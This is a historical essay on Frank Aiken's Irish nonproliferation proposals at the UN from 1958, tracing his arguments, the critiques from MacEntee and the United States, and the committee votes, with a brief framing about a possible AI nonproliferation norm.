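# Ireland's UN resolutions of 1958–1961, the origin of nuclear nonproliferation, and whether small states could start an AI nonproliferation norm

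## The nuclear situation in 1958 and what a UN resolution can do

The Irish Resolutions are three resolutions on the spread of nuclear weapons that the United Nations General Assembly adopted at Ireland's urging, resolution 1380 in 1959, 1576 in 1960 and 1665 in 1961. In resolution 1665, which diplomats came to call the Irish Resolution, the Assembly called for a treaty under which states with nuclear weapons would not relinquish control of them to others, and states without them would not make or acquire them. This exchange of commitments became the core of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Ireland had no nuclear weapons or nuclear industry, and had joined the UN less than three years before its campaign began.

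Ireland's campaign bears on artificial intelligence because no shared rule stops states from passing on the most dangerous AI capabilities or acquiring them. American and Chinese companies build most of the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Countries such as Canada, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland have strong AI research but lack the computing power to lead. Whether countries like these could start such a rule before the United States and China accept one depends partly on what conditions Ireland's campaign needed, and therefore on the nuclear politics of 1958.

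### Three nuclear states and a fourth on the way

Three states had nuclear weapons in 1958: the United States, which built the first in 1945; the Soviet Union, which tested in 1949; and Britain, which tested in 1952. France was close to having them. State Department analysts (1957) reported that France had begun to produce plutonium in weapons quantities, and it tested its first bomb in February 1960. American officials called the prospect of more nuclear states the "fourth country problem".

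In a secret 1957 memorandum, *Likelihood and Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Production in Fourth Countries*, the CIA judged that Canada could build a weapon within a year of deciding to, France in 1958 and Sweden in 1961, all from their own resources. West Germany would need about five years, given access to good uranium, and Belgium up to ten. China, Israel, Australia and Poland would all need a good deal of foreign help. Canada could have moved fastest but felt no domestic pressure to do so. Only the French, Swedish and possibly Chinese governments were seriously considering a programme.

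The problem looked urgent because one country's decision to build a bomb could lead others to do the same. The CIA analysts thought that if France built a bomb alone, West Germany would almost certainly follow, despite its promise not to. Bombs in Western Europe would in turn lead China to press the Soviet Union harder for weapons of its own. France and West Germany wanted the bomb for standing and protection, while Sweden saw it mainly as a way to enforce its neutrality.

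Nuclear know-how was also becoming easier to get, partly because President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme was spreading civilian nuclear technology. The National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005) collects declassified American forecasts from the period. In June 1957 the forecasters counted up to ten countries with the potential to make nuclear weapons on a limited scale, and thought it nearly certain that more countries would have them within a decade. They doubted that this would make general war much more likely, but a year later they expected the spread, in most cases, to raise the chance of general war by widening local conflicts. By 1963 forecasters estimated that a minimal programme, producing two bombs a year, would cost no more than $180 million.

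Some of these forecasts turned out to be wrong, since Canada, Sweden, Japan and West Germany never built a bomb. But a foreign minister in 1958 had only the forecasts to rely on.

### Why the disarmament talks were stuck

By 1958, governments had failed for twelve years to agree on the obvious remedy, abolishing nuclear weapons. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control the facilities and materials needed for a bomb. The idea came from a committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and its panel of consultants. Baruch's main addition was penalties for violators. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* says he wanted these to be "immediate and certain", with no state able to veto them in the Security Council.

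Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later by proposing the opposite order, with a convention prohibiting the weapons first and measures to check compliance afterward. He also refused any weakening of the veto. The Americans would not give up their bombs until controls existed, but the Soviet Union refused to accept controls while the Americans were still armed with them. At the end of December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council.

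Better drafting probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a Soviet bomb, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's view, forty years later, that Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

The dispute over sequence continued after the plan failed. At talks in London in 1957, the Western powers offered the Soviet Union a package: cuts in forces, an end to the production of fissionable material for weapons, smaller stocks, a suspension of tests and safeguards against surprise attack. In the *Final Communiqué* (1957), NATO governments complained that the Soviet Union had rejected the whole package, although 56 UN members had approved it, and was now boycotting the UN Disarmament Commission. This is one side's account, but the deadlock was real, and either superpower could block any measure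 it disliked in the Security Council.

The one opening was on nuclear testing. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to study whether outsiders could detect a secret test, and they agreed on more than most people had expected. Political talks between the three nuclear powers were to open there on 31 October. A test ban would make it harder for other states to develop nuclear weapons, because they would need tests more than a state with a proven design. But the CIA analysts thought France might manage to produce weapons without testing.

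### NATO's nuclear sharing and the German question

Meanwhile the United States was moving its nuclear weapons closer to other countries' armies. They had been in Europe since 1954. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead between continents. European allies began to wonder whether an American president would still risk American cities to defend theirs. At a NATO summit in Paris that December, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles offered the allies intermediate-range missiles. Time's *The Paris Conference We Arm to Parley* reported that these would be assigned to any member that wanted them and that NATO's commander judged to need them. The allies agreed to accept missiles and to stockpile nuclear warheads in Europe.

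*The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) describes how the system worked. In peacetime the warheads sat on an ally's territory, with its consent, in American custody. In a war the American president could release them to NATO's supreme commander, who was always an American. Only then could crews, many of whom were to be European, fit the warheads to the missiles, guns and aircraft that would deliver them, and only then did control pass to NATO. From 1957, according to the PIR Center's *Russia US Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue* (2025), the United States supplied non-nuclear allies with missiles that could carry nuclear or conventional warheads and with kits to convert fighter-bombers, and trained their forces to use them.

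American officials could argue that sharing nuclear weapons with allies did not spread them, because no ally controlled a warhead in peacetime and American law forbade it. They could also argue that sharing prevented the spread. CIA analysts expected that a NATO pool, in which all members had a voice over use, might satisfy allies who would otherwise build their own weapons. This argument has some merit, but American forecasters conceded in 1960 that stationing the weapons abroad and training local forces to use them carried risks.

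To Moscow, the same arrangements looked like a German army learning to fight with atomic weapons thirteen years after the war. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to manufacture such weapons on its territory, but the promise did not cover weapons supplied by an ally. After Sputnik, West German and French officials were discussing nuclear cooperation, and American analysts could not tell whether joint work with Italy on missiles would lead to a bomb. Those analysts judged that the Soviet leaders worried about the fourth-country problem "above all because of possible West German production". The Soviet leaders also objected to sharing, and Mervyn O'Driscoll, in the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*, describes them as opposed even to German troops learning to use the weapons.

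Both superpowers had reasons to want fewer nuclear states. According to the VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019* (2020), the United States feared that a nuclear-armed ally might drag it into catastrophe. But any rule against "transferring" nuclear weapons would have to settle whether NATO's stockpiles counted as a transfer, and the two governments disagreed sharply about that.

### Earlier proposals

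Other countries had raised the spread of nuclear weapons before Ireland did, but most of their proposals addressed it only indirectly. India sent the Disarmament Commission a memorandum in 1956. A summary in the Digital Archive, an online collection of Cold War documents, lists its four initial steps: suspend test explosions, dismantle some existing bombs, publicly declare a willingness to make no more, and publish military budgets. None of these steps dealt specifically with new nuclear states, although a general end to testing would have hindered them. The commission did not vote on India's plan for a test suspension. A British minister told Parliament that the commission had referred the plan, along with every other proposal before it, to a sub-committee for further study (Hansard, 1956). In a later debate recorded by the United Nations, a delegate said that India had been "showered with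 praise" but that still nobody had acted.

The superpowers' own packages came closer. In the spring of 1957 Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament negotiator, was working on an agreement between the three nuclear powers that other states would then be invited to join. CIA analysts thought this could put very great pressure on France. They also expected France to insist that its promise would hold only while the three kept disarming. The Western package of August 1957 contained a pledge not to transfer nuclear weapons out of one's control or accept them from others, except for use in self-defence. Soviet negotiators objected that an aggressor could always plead self-defence, and they also wanted a ban on stationing the weapons in foreign countries.

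That pledge already contained both halves of the later Irish bargain, refusing to give nuclear weapons and refusing to receive them. But it was one clause in a long list of measures, and the Soviet Union rejected the whole list.

In October 1957 Poland's foreign minister, Adam Rapacki, proposed a regional ban to the General Assembly, under which Poland, Czechoslovakia and the two German states would neither make nuclear weapons nor allow any on their soil. The Rapacki Plan would have directly addressed the prospect of a German bomb. It would also have removed American warheads from West Germany while leaving the larger Soviet conventional forces in place, and the United States rejected it in the spring of 1958.

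Shaker's (2016) detailed history of the NPT negotiations opens with the Irish proposals of 1958 rather than with any of these. That seems a fair place to start, because before then nobody had got governments to consider the spread of nuclear weapons separately from tests, troop cuts and the future of Germany.

### What the General Assembly could do

With the Security Council deadlocked, the General Assembly was the place for a small state to raise such a question, since every UN member has one vote there and none has a veto. The Assembly had 81 members in the autumn of 1958. In its early years, most members had leaned towards the United States. The Soviet Union saw this danger from the start, so in 1945 it insisted that the UN Atomic Energy Commission report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

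A disarmament proposal goes first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and security for the Assembly and includes all its members. A delegation submits a draft, alone or with co-sponsors. Others may propose amendments, and any delegate may ask for a separate vote on a paragraph or for a roll call, which records each country's position. If a simple majority approves the draft, it goes to the plenary, the full Assembly, where important questions of peace and security need a two-thirds majority.

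Both majorities count only the votes for and against, so in a chamber of 81, thirty votes in favour and none against would carry a text even if every other state abstained. Such a resolution may have very little political effect if the abstainers are the countries whose conduct it is meant to change. Abstaining suits a government that dislikes a proposal but does not want to be on record opposing a popular cause.

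The Assembly can also adopt a text by acclamation, without a vote, so a government with doubts can let it pass without recording an abstention. Such degrees of agreement matter to diplomats. In The Irish Times article *How Ireland sowed seeds for nuclear disarmament*, a member of Ireland's 1961 delegation writes that "consensus", unlike "unanimity", leaves room for reservations.

A General Assembly resolution does not bind governments, no matter how it passes. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can discuss disarmament and recommend principles to governments, but only the Security Council can make decisions that members must carry out. The Assembly can also put a subject on next year's agenda, ask governments to negotiate, refer a question to a particular body, and supply wording that negotiators may later use.

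The effect of a General Assembly resolution has depended heavily on the great powers. During the Suez crisis of November 1956, the Assembly called for a ceasefire in Egypt and then for a UN force to oversee it. Britain and France, facing opposition from the United States, withdrew. In the same weeks, the Assembly called on the Soviet Union to take its troops out of Hungary, but the Soviet Union kept them there.

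Ireland owed its UN seat to an Assembly resolution. The Soviet Union had vetoed its application in 1946, citing Ireland's wartime neutrality and the lack of diplomatic relations between the two countries. In 1955 Paul Martin of Canada proposed that the Assembly support admitting a group of waiting states together. According to *Ireland 60 Years at the United Nations*, by the Royal Irish Academy and the National Archives of Ireland, Martin gathered 27 co-sponsors and had American and Soviet support. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 8 December. It could not compel the Security Council, and two vetoes nearly blocked the admissions, but on 14 December the Soviet Union relented and the Council recommended sixteen new members, including Ireland.

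Ireland, a new UN member, was anti-communist and friendly to the West, but it stayed out of NATO and claimed to follow an independent line at the UN. From March 1957 its minister for external affairs was Frank Aiken, a senior figure in the governing Fianna Fáil party and a close ally of the prime minister, Éamon de Valera. On 19 September 1958 Aiken told the General Assembly that the "nuclear club" should admit no more members, for its own sake as well as everyone else's. In the *Address by Mr. Frank Aiken to the United Nations General Assembly* (1958), he counted four members, including France, which did not conduct its first test until seventeen months later.

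## Aiken's case for stopping the spread first, and the objections to it

Aiken only outlined his argument on 19 September 1958, then developed it in a speech to the First Committee on 17 October. Aiken's *Press Release containing a Speech by Minister of External Affairs Frank Aiken* (1958) contains that speech, a draft resolution and amendments to an American-backed text on nuclear testing. On 31 October he answered his critics in the committee. His argument starts from pessimism about disarmament and ends in a fairly modest request, and several of the steps in between are open to dispute.

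### Giving up on abolition for now

Aiken wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but in September he told the Assembly that it was "quite vain" to expect this soon. Even if the nuclear powers agreed in principle, nobody knew how to verify that they had destroyed every bomb, and a few hidden ones could cause havoc. The largest powers also would not disarm while they thought they needed the weapons to defend themselves. In the meantime he hoped for a stable stalemate, in which each great power knew that starting a general war would destroy it. He compared his policy to the way bees seal an intruder in wax when they cannot throw it out.

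In a circular to Irish missions abroad, the Department of External Affairs (1961) explained that, in Aiken's view, no nuclear power would trust its opponent to destroy all its weapons under any inspection system people could devise. He thought an honest government would give up its bombs only once it had learned to trust a world authority with the force to deal with a cheat, which might take "many generations".

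In private Aiken went further, telling the U.S. Mission to the United Nations that disarmament might prove impossible even in the long run, but that an agreement not to transfer nuclear weapons could still bring lasting stability. In public, however, he presented stopping the spread as a step towards abolition. The two views are compatible, because freezing the number of nuclear states could be worthwhile even if abolition never followed. But a government considering renouncing the bomb for good would have wanted to know which view he really held.

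Aiken thought a freeze would help because every new nuclear state is one more government that has to agree before anyone can disarm. His draft resolution stated that more owners would make a general agreement harder to reach. The United Nations' *First Committee, 970th Meeting* (1958) records him citing a similar Soviet remark, that tests would be harder to stop as more states learned to make the bomb. He also borrowed the Argentine delegate's image of containing a fire while others try to put it out. He insisted that the freeze was not a substitute for disarmament, although nothing in his draft would have kept the nuclear powers from treating it as one.

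### Does the danger grow faster than the number of owners?

Aiken also claimed that each new owner makes nuclear war more likely, and that the danger grows faster than the number of owners. In October he said the danger seemed likely to increase "in geometric progression".

In a geometric progression, each new owner would multiply the danger by the same factor. To test whether it does, suppose the number of owners rose from the four Aiken counted to sixteen. Sixteen was plausible at the time. The United Nations' *First Committee, 1056th Meeting* (1959) records a delegate citing American press reports that at least twelve countries, besides the existing three, could begin producing nuclear weapons in about five years.

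One way to measure the danger is to count the pairs of nuclear states that might fight each other. With n nuclear states there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so four states make 6 pairs and sixteen make 120. Quadrupling the number of states multiplies the number of pairs by twenty, but this growth is quadratic, not geometric. The count also overstates the danger, since most pairs of countries have no quarrel that could lead to war.

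Another way to estimate the danger is to assume that each owner has a fixed chance of using a weapon in any year. If that chance is 1% and the owners act independently, the chance that at least one of n owners uses a weapon is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is about 4% a year for four owners and 15% for sixteen, so the danger rises slightly more slowly than the number of owners. Geometric growth could not last long in any case, because a 4% risk that doubled with each new owner would pass 100% at the fifth newcomer.

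Aiken's argument therefore depends on later owners being more dangerous than earlier ones, because the number of owners alone does not support his claim. The table shows how much this assumption matters. The risks are invented for illustration, and the first four owners each have a 1% yearly risk throughout.

| Yearly risk for each of twelve newcomers | Chance of use in a year, four owners | Chance of use in a year, sixteen owners |
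|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 10% |
| 1% | 4% | 15% |
| 3% | 4% | 33% |

Aiken gave two reasons for expecting something like the bottom row. First, the countries that already had the bomb were rich and urban, with a great deal to lose, but it would become simpler and cheaper to make, as other military inventions had, and would reach states with much less to lose. Second, the great powers held each other back because each could retaliate, but a small state that got the bomb before its enemy would have an enormous advantage and would be "sorely tempted" to use it before the enemy caught up. He also thought nuclear weapons would eventually reach revolutionary groups, as portable weapons always had.

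The strongest attack on the first of these reasons came from Aiken's cabinet colleague Seán MacEntee, the minister for health and Tánaiste (deputy prime minister). In a paper for the cabinet, *Nuclear Weapons* (1961), MacEntee called it absurd to assume that new owners would behave less responsibly than Russia, the United States or France. Nuclear weapons were expensive and needed highly trained people, so he thought only advanced countries were likely to have them. He also thought Ireland, the Netherlands or Denmark would be much less likely to use the bomb than the United States or Russia.

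MacEntee was probably right about Denmark, but American forecasters were also watching China and Israel, which had enemies close by. And his objection does not address the point about timing, because even a responsible government might be tempted to strike while it alone had the bomb.

It also matters less than it seems to. If MacEntee was right and the newcomers were only half as dangerous as the first four, the total risk in the table would still more than double, from 4% to 10%. Adding owners could leave the total unchanged or lower it only if the new owners made the old ones safer. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Arms Control in a Cold War* suggests that smaller nuclear powers might restrain the two superpowers, though it predicts more instability on balance. On the table's figures, even restraint that removed all the risk from the original four would not be enough, because twelve newcomers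 at 0.5% each would add almost 6% a year.

The last step in Aiken's argument was from a local war to a general one. He warned that one obsolete bomb of the Hiroshima type, in the hands of a small and desperate country, "could be the detonator" for a world war, because the great powers backed opposite sides in most local conflicts. This is the weakest step. He had already said that the great powers were deterred because they knew a general war would destroy them, and the same knowledge would give them a strong reason to stay out of a client's nuclear war. He could reply that governments make mistakes in a crisis and might not know who had fired. That shows the danger was real, but not how large it was.

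### A promise from each side

Aiken therefore concluded that the world should freeze the number of nuclear states. In September he proposed doing this in three steps. First, the nuclear powers would promise not to supply nuclear weapons to anyone else. The Assembly would then call on all other states not to make or acquire them. Finally, those states would sign a convention, under which they would also accept UN supervision of their peaceful nuclear work.

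His proposals to the committee in October were much smaller. His draft resolution asked only for a commission to study the danger and report the following year. He put the bargain itself in his amendments to the text on testing. The amendments urged the nuclear powers not to supply the weapons and other states not to start making them. Both requests would apply only during the test-ban talks and any resulting suspension of tests. According to Dáil Éireann's *Nuclear Weapons* (1962), Aiken later told the Irish parliament that he had always wanted a permanent agreement, and that each year's text was the most he thought other governments would accept.

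The promise had to come from both sides. A promise by the nuclear powers alone would not stop a country with enough money and skill from building its own bomb. If only the other countries promised, they would be taking a serious risk, as Aiken explained on 31 October. A state might be willing to do without the bomb as long as its rival did too. But while a great power was free to give the rival a finished weapon, the state could suddenly find itself at the rival's mercy, and the obvious protection was to build a bomb first. A promise by the suppliers would remove or at least reduce that fear.

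The two promises were unequal. The nuclear powers would keep all their weapons and promise only not to share them, which they had their own reasons not to do, while the other states would give up nuclear weapons altogether. Aiken admitted in September that he was asking for a much greater sacrifice from the larger non-nuclear states than from small ones. Ireland was giving up very little, since it could not have built a bomb anyway.

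In his October speech he listed four objections to the proposal and answered them in turn. They concerned inequality, alliances, test bans and cheating.

### Inequality and prestige

Some countries objected that Aiken was dividing the world into nuclear haves and have-nots, and that this violated the equality of sovereign states and lowered the standing of the have-nots. Hautecouverture's *Non prolifération et désarmement* (2007) names France and Argentina among them. The objection is a little odd coming from France, since Aiken had counted France among the haves in September.

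Aiken replied that every state had a right to make nuclear weapons and he was only asking some of them not to exercise it. A state does not lose its sovereignty by agreeing to limit its own conduct, or else every treaty would be an attack on sovereignty. This seems legally right, but it does not show that the arrangement was fair. Aiken had been more candid a month earlier, in September, when he said that the Assembly would be recognising a "privileged status" for certain powers and asked the rest to accept their own position as permanent.

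MacEntee objected to this, writing that the proposal split UN members into two classes and denied one a right that the other already had. In his view, the favoured class was the states that had been rich and powerful enough to get nuclear weapons first, so the principle behind the proposal was "that might is right". He exaggerated when he added that the nuclear states would not be affected at all. Nobody was asking them to give up any bombs, but by then the Assembly had asked them not to hand over control of their weapons or the information needed to make them.

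On 31 October Aiken tried a different answer. He asked whether his critics would prefer an "atomic democracy", in which every state had nuclear weapons. Even if such a world could be stable, he said, the world would first pass through a period when some states had the bomb and their rivals did not, and that would be more dangerous than the present. This is a good answer to anyone who wanted equality through more bombs, but it doesn't answer those who wanted equality through disarmament. Aiken could only repeat to them that disarmament was out of reach for now, and his draft only recognised it as the UN's aim.

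Some governments felt that renouncing the bomb while others kept it would make them look second-rate, though Aiken noted that they seldom said so openly. He thought that countries with "the skill and resources necessary" to build nuclear weapons would instead win the world's admiration, and gain influence from it, by choosing not to build them.

There was not much evidence for this in 1958. The United Nations' *First Committee, 954th Meeting* (1958) records the Spanish delegate saying that practically every nation sought nuclear weapons once they came within reach. He gave France and Sweden as examples, although he agreed with Aiken that a country could have moral force without nuclear weapons. Aiken's claim is better read as an attempt to change what governments admired than as a description of it. If enough governments treated restraint as a mark of standing, it would become one. Ireland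 was in a poor position to set the example because it could not build a bomb and so would get no credit for not building one. Aiken needed a country like Sweden or Canada to do that.

### Alliances and test bans

The objection about alliances mattered most to the Western governments. Canada's delegate shared Aiken's fear that nuclear weapons would spread and joined his appeal to other states not to make them, but would not accept a complete ban on transfers until disarmament progressed. The State Department privately told American diplomats that the United States had to reserve the right to make nuclear weapons available to its allies.

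Aiken called the objection more hypothetical than actual, because no nuclear power had yet found it necessary to put its weapons under an ally's control. He thought they had held back because alliances are temporary, and a government that gives an ally the bomb may one day find it in the hands of an opponent. He argued that any military advantage that handing over weapons might bring in the future would be worth giving up to stop the spread, especially as the war it was meant for would destroy both sides.

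Aiken's description of existing practice was accurate. The State Department made the same point in a telegram that October, noting that American law prohibited giving others custody of the weapons. But NATO planned for allied crews to use some of the American warheads in a war, and Aiken's reply dealt only with handing over control in peacetime, which was not what worried the allies. His wording added to the problem because the amendment told nuclear powers not to "supply" other states with nuclear weapons, which could easily cover the NATO arrangements. He came to accept that he could not ask countries that relied on nuclear-armed allies to expel those allies. In 1962 he told the Dáil that a resolution with that demand would not have passed.

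Aiken found it easier to answer the claim that a test ban would be enough by itself. A technically able state, he said, could build up a stockpile without testing and be practically certain that the weapons would work. The United States had dropped the Hiroshima bomb without testing that design. Aiken added that a state could also receive finished bombs from someone else and would not need to test them. A test ban would have slowed the spread, particularly of more advanced weapons, but states could still have acquired weapons in either of these ways.

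### Cheating and enforcement

Aiken conceded that the objection about cheating had "more substance than the other three". Nobody had a sure way of detecting nuclear weapons that had not gone off, so one government could secretly deliver them to another. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, said the United States could not accept an obligation if nobody could verify that others were keeping it. American officials also feared that the Soviet Union could evade the rule while the West would have to obey it.

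Aiken answered that a nuclear power would gain little from cheating. Nuclear weapons bring influence, and a government that gave some to an ally would lose part of its influence. It would also risk exposure, which would be certain if the ally ever used the weapons, and even governments used to criticism care about propaganda defeats. Irish diplomats admitted to the Americans that Soviet and satellite forces were so closely integrated that nobody could verify a transfer between them, but still thought fear of discovery would deter Moscow. The Americans replied that Moscow had a long record of defying Assembly resolutions.

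American diplomats in Dublin found what looks like a fatal flaw in this argument. Commenting on a later version of it in U.S. Embassy Dublin's *Article by Mr. Aiken on Preventing Wider Dissemination of Nuclear Weapons* (1961), they pointed out that no agreement was needed if keeping the promise was clearly in everyone's interest, and that otherwise the agreement needed inspection and control.

I think the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a government's interest can depend on what others do. The United States might prefer not to give Germany warheads as long as the Soviet Union gave none to China, but change its mind if it thought the Soviet Union was arming China. In that case an agreement is useful even without inspectors, because it gives each side a reason to expect restraint from the other. But it works only as long as each side trusts the other to keep it, and secret transfers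 would weaken that trust. The embassy was right that Aiken needed some kind of verification, at least in the long run.

Aiken's better argument, in the same article, was that cheating on this agreement would do much less harm than cheating on disarmament. A country that destroyed all its bombs would be defenceless if its enemy secretly kept some, but a country that only promised not to share its bombs would still have its own arsenal if its enemy broke the same promise. The embassy replied that a breach which caused less horror would also be more tempting. That is true, but Aiken's argument still worked for the nuclear powers, which were giving up the least. A non-nuclear state could not safely take the same risk, because it had no arsenal to fall back on if a rival secretly got the bomb.

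Aiken's 1958 amendments also had a gap, because they covered only the supply of weapons and not technical help in building them. *The Race Against the H-Bomb*, a pamphlet from the period, lists such help from a nuclear power to a country that could not build the weapons alone as one of several ways they might spread, and gives France and Israel as its example. As Hautecouverture notes, the Soviet Union signed an agreement in October 1957 to transfer nuclear technology to China, and it did not repudiate the agreement until June 1959. This case supports Aiken in part, because the Soviet leaders did eventually decide that helping an ally was against their interests. But they took almost two years to decide this, and any knowledge they shared in that time would have been harder to take back than warheads.

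MacEntee doubted that anyone could enforce the rule, even if everybody could see a violation. He asked who had the resources to stop the great powers if they chose to arm their allies. He also asked whether the UN could prevent India or Pakistan from following if China got the bomb, and whether it would even be justified in trying. He was careless in places, writing as if Britain had no nuclear weapons, though it had first tested one more than eight years earlier. But later events in Asia supported his doubts, as China tested a bomb in 1964, India in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998.

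MacEntee was less convincing about why other governments supported the Irish proposal. By January 1961 no state had voted against it, which he took as a sign of cynicism, since governments would not bother to oppose a proposal they expected to come to nothing. Some may well have reasoned that way. However, American officials had called the proposal "potentially dangerous" in October 1958 and told their delegation to talk the Irish out of it, which suggests they took it seriously. MacEntee himself wanted the cabinet to look closely at the list of states that had abstained, and he noted that no European country had joined Ireland as a sponsor.

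He advised dropping the proposal. It had been useful as a "gimmick" for attracting attention, he wrote, but even that effect was wearing off. The Wilson Center describes his paper as an early version of later criticisms of the NPT, and adds that Aiken, who had heard such objections before, was relatively untroubled by it. Aiken overcame MacEntee's opposition in the cabinet and continued to pursue the proposal.

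## How the proposal moved through the Assembly, 1958–1960

Aiken brought his proposal to the Assembly every autumn from 1958 to 1961. In 1958 he asked for a study commission and two promises, but got a vote on only one paragraph.

### 1958: a vote on one paragraph

Ireland's draft resolution and its amendments to the American-backed text on testing reached the First Committee together. Adding the two promises to the testing text made tactical sense because delegates that autumn talked about little except tests. But it also meant asking the United States to write the Irish bargain into its own resolution, which Washington opposed.

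The United States opposed the Irish proposals in friendly terms. In a cable of 24 October, signed by Dulles, the US State Department (1958) told its UN delegation that it could begin by agreeing with Ireland's basic objectives. Stopping the uncontrolled spread of nuclear weapons was a "cardinal objective" of US disarmament policy too. But besides objecting that nobody could verify the promises, the United States did not want a ban on transfers as an isolated step. Dulles argued that as long as governments had reason to fear attack, they had to stay free to arrange their own defence, and that in serious danger they would ignore an absolute ban. He also opposed the study commission because he thought it would end up examining the whole disarmament problem, which was the Disarmament Commission's job.

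Dulles's alternative was a worldwide halt to producing fissionable material for weapons. He thought inspectors could verify it and that it would lead directly to the result Ireland wanted. Without new material, other countries could not build bombs, but a nuclear power could still give an ally a bomb it had already made. The Soviet Union had already rejected the idea.

The cable ended with another reason not to vote for the Irish text, one the delegates could not use in public. Dulles did not consider the plan to stockpile warheads for NATO allies a spread of nuclear weapons, but he expected others to call it one, and a vote for the text would have made that accusation harder to answer.

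The statement that Washington shared the aim was partly courtesy, since it came first in a list of things to tell other delegates, but I think it was also true. Even the secret part of the cable relied on the American law against transferring custody of nuclear weapons. The Americans wanted to protect a particular arrangement with their allies, and Ireland could try to word its resolution so that it didn't prohibit that arrangement.

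The committee voted on the night of 31 October, a few hours after the test-ban talks had opened in Geneva. It had nine draft resolutions before it and sat until 1:05 a.m. The UN General Assembly's *Question of disarmament* (1958) records that Aiken first moved to adjourn so that delegations could study his draft, but lost by 36 votes to 26. The committee then adopted the American-backed text without Ireland's amendments, which were not put to a vote. Ireland voted in favour of the text.

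When the Irish draft came up, Aiken asked for a roll call on its second paragraph alone, which recognised the spread of nuclear weapons as a danger to peace and disarmament. Thirty-seven states voted for the paragraph, none voted against it and 44 abstained. Aiken then withdrew the whole draft. (The Wilson Center's notes put the withdrawal before the roll call, but the committee's own record has it afterwards.)

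The Soviet bloc voted in favour, along with India, Sweden, Mexico and Ghana. The United States, Britain and France abstained, as did every other NATO country in the UN except Iceland. Few of the abstainers seem to have doubted that the danger was real. Australia's delegate said that he thought the problem was very important, but that he had abstained because he did not want to support the next paragraph, which set up the commission.

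Aiken later gave the Irish parliament four reasons for withdrawing the proposal (Oireachtas, *Nuclear Disarmament*, 1959). He said that the vote had achieved his main purpose, and that it would have been wrong to divide the committee over mere machinery. He also said that the Assembly was setting up a new Disarmament Commission that could take on the matter, and that many governments had not had time to study the proposal. They might have voted against it, which would have made it harder for them to agree later.

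Frederick Boland, Ireland's permanent representative at the UN, was blunter in private. In *Letter from Frederick H. Boland to Con Cremin* (1958), he told the head of his department that Aiken had overestimated his support because he took polite remarks for commitments. Aiken had wanted to push the draft to a vote even after it was clear that the Western powers would resist it, and "only changed his mind at the very last minute". Boland thought the whole Western camp would have voted against it, and delegates were grateful to Aiken for sparing them the embarrassment. The two accounts are largely consistent, since Aiken's fourth reason comes close to admitting that he would have lost.

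Formally, Aiken had gained very little. The committee's vote on one paragraph of a withdrawn draft did not amount to a resolution, and the paragraph asked nobody to do anything. However, no government had denied the danger, and the committee's rapporteur told the full Assembly so on 4 November. In the plenary record, also part of the UN General Assembly's *Question of disarmament* (1958), Iceland's delegate calls the paragraph "a timely warning". Aiken could now say that the committee had recognised the danger, which six weeks earlier had been one minister's opinion.

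### 1959: a text the Americans could vote for

Ireland used the vote almost at once. In June 1959, Boland (1959) cited the roll call in *The Prevention of the Wider Dissemination of Nuclear Weapons* when he asked the Secretary-General to give the subject its own item on the Assembly's agenda. The Irish draft would then no longer have to compete late at night with resolutions on testing.

In 1958 Aiken had tabled a draft and then looked for votes, but this time his diplomats sounded out opinion first. On 23 June Boland called on James Barco, a senior member of the American mission, and told him that Ireland wanted to hear other governments' views before putting down a resolution. In a second *Letter from Frederick H. Boland to Con Cremin*, Boland (1959) expressed the hope that if the Americans could not vote for the text, they would at least not feel obliged to vote against it. Barco was fairly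 encouraging, but he said that inspection was the main obstacle and that Britain and France were both "jumpy" about the subject, for different reasons. Officials in the UN Secretariat liked the proposal, and the Romanian ambassador said his group found it constructive.

The US State Department was less encouraging. In a telegram to its Dublin embassy, apparently the one of 15 July 1959, it again said that it shared the basic objective but refused any obligation without verification. It now called the lack of verification "perhaps" the most important reason for its refusal. It also complained that the proposal put the United States and the Soviet Union on the same plane, although only Washington would feel public pressure to obey an Assembly resolution, and that a debate would give the Soviet Union a platform for attacking NATO's nuclear sharing.

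Aiken had his own complaint that month about new American agreements to share nuclear information with some NATO allies. According to the Wilson Center's notes, Eoin MacWhite, an official in his department, talked him out of a formal protest. MacWhite had concluded that the agreements covered only what allied troops needed for training, and he thought a strong denunciation would do more harm than good. Condemning NATO's arrangements in July would have made it harder for Aiken to ask NATO governments for their votes in November.

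On 5 August the American ambassador, Scott McLeod, called on Aiken to collect a revised draft. McLeod's report, the US State Department's *Irish Draft Resolution on Nuclear Club* (1959), gives the full text. In 1958 Aiken had wanted the nuclear powers not to "supply" the weapons. The revised draft instead asked them to refrain from "handing over the control" of the weapons, and asked other states to refrain from making them. An American warhead in American custody on an ally's soil would not obviously break that rule. The draft also called for a study of inspection and control, as the Americans had demanded.

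The new draft asked either the Disarmament Commission or the four governments whose foreign ministers had been meeting in Geneva (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France) to work towards an agreement, but it did not yet ask any state to accept the bargain. Aiken explained that his previous draft had mistakenly referred to the nuclear talks in Geneva, which France was not attending, and that he had always meant France to be the fourth and last member of the nuclear club. McLeod confirmed that Aiken had been telling him so since 1958, but noted that opponents in the Dáil had just criticised Aiken for leaving France out.

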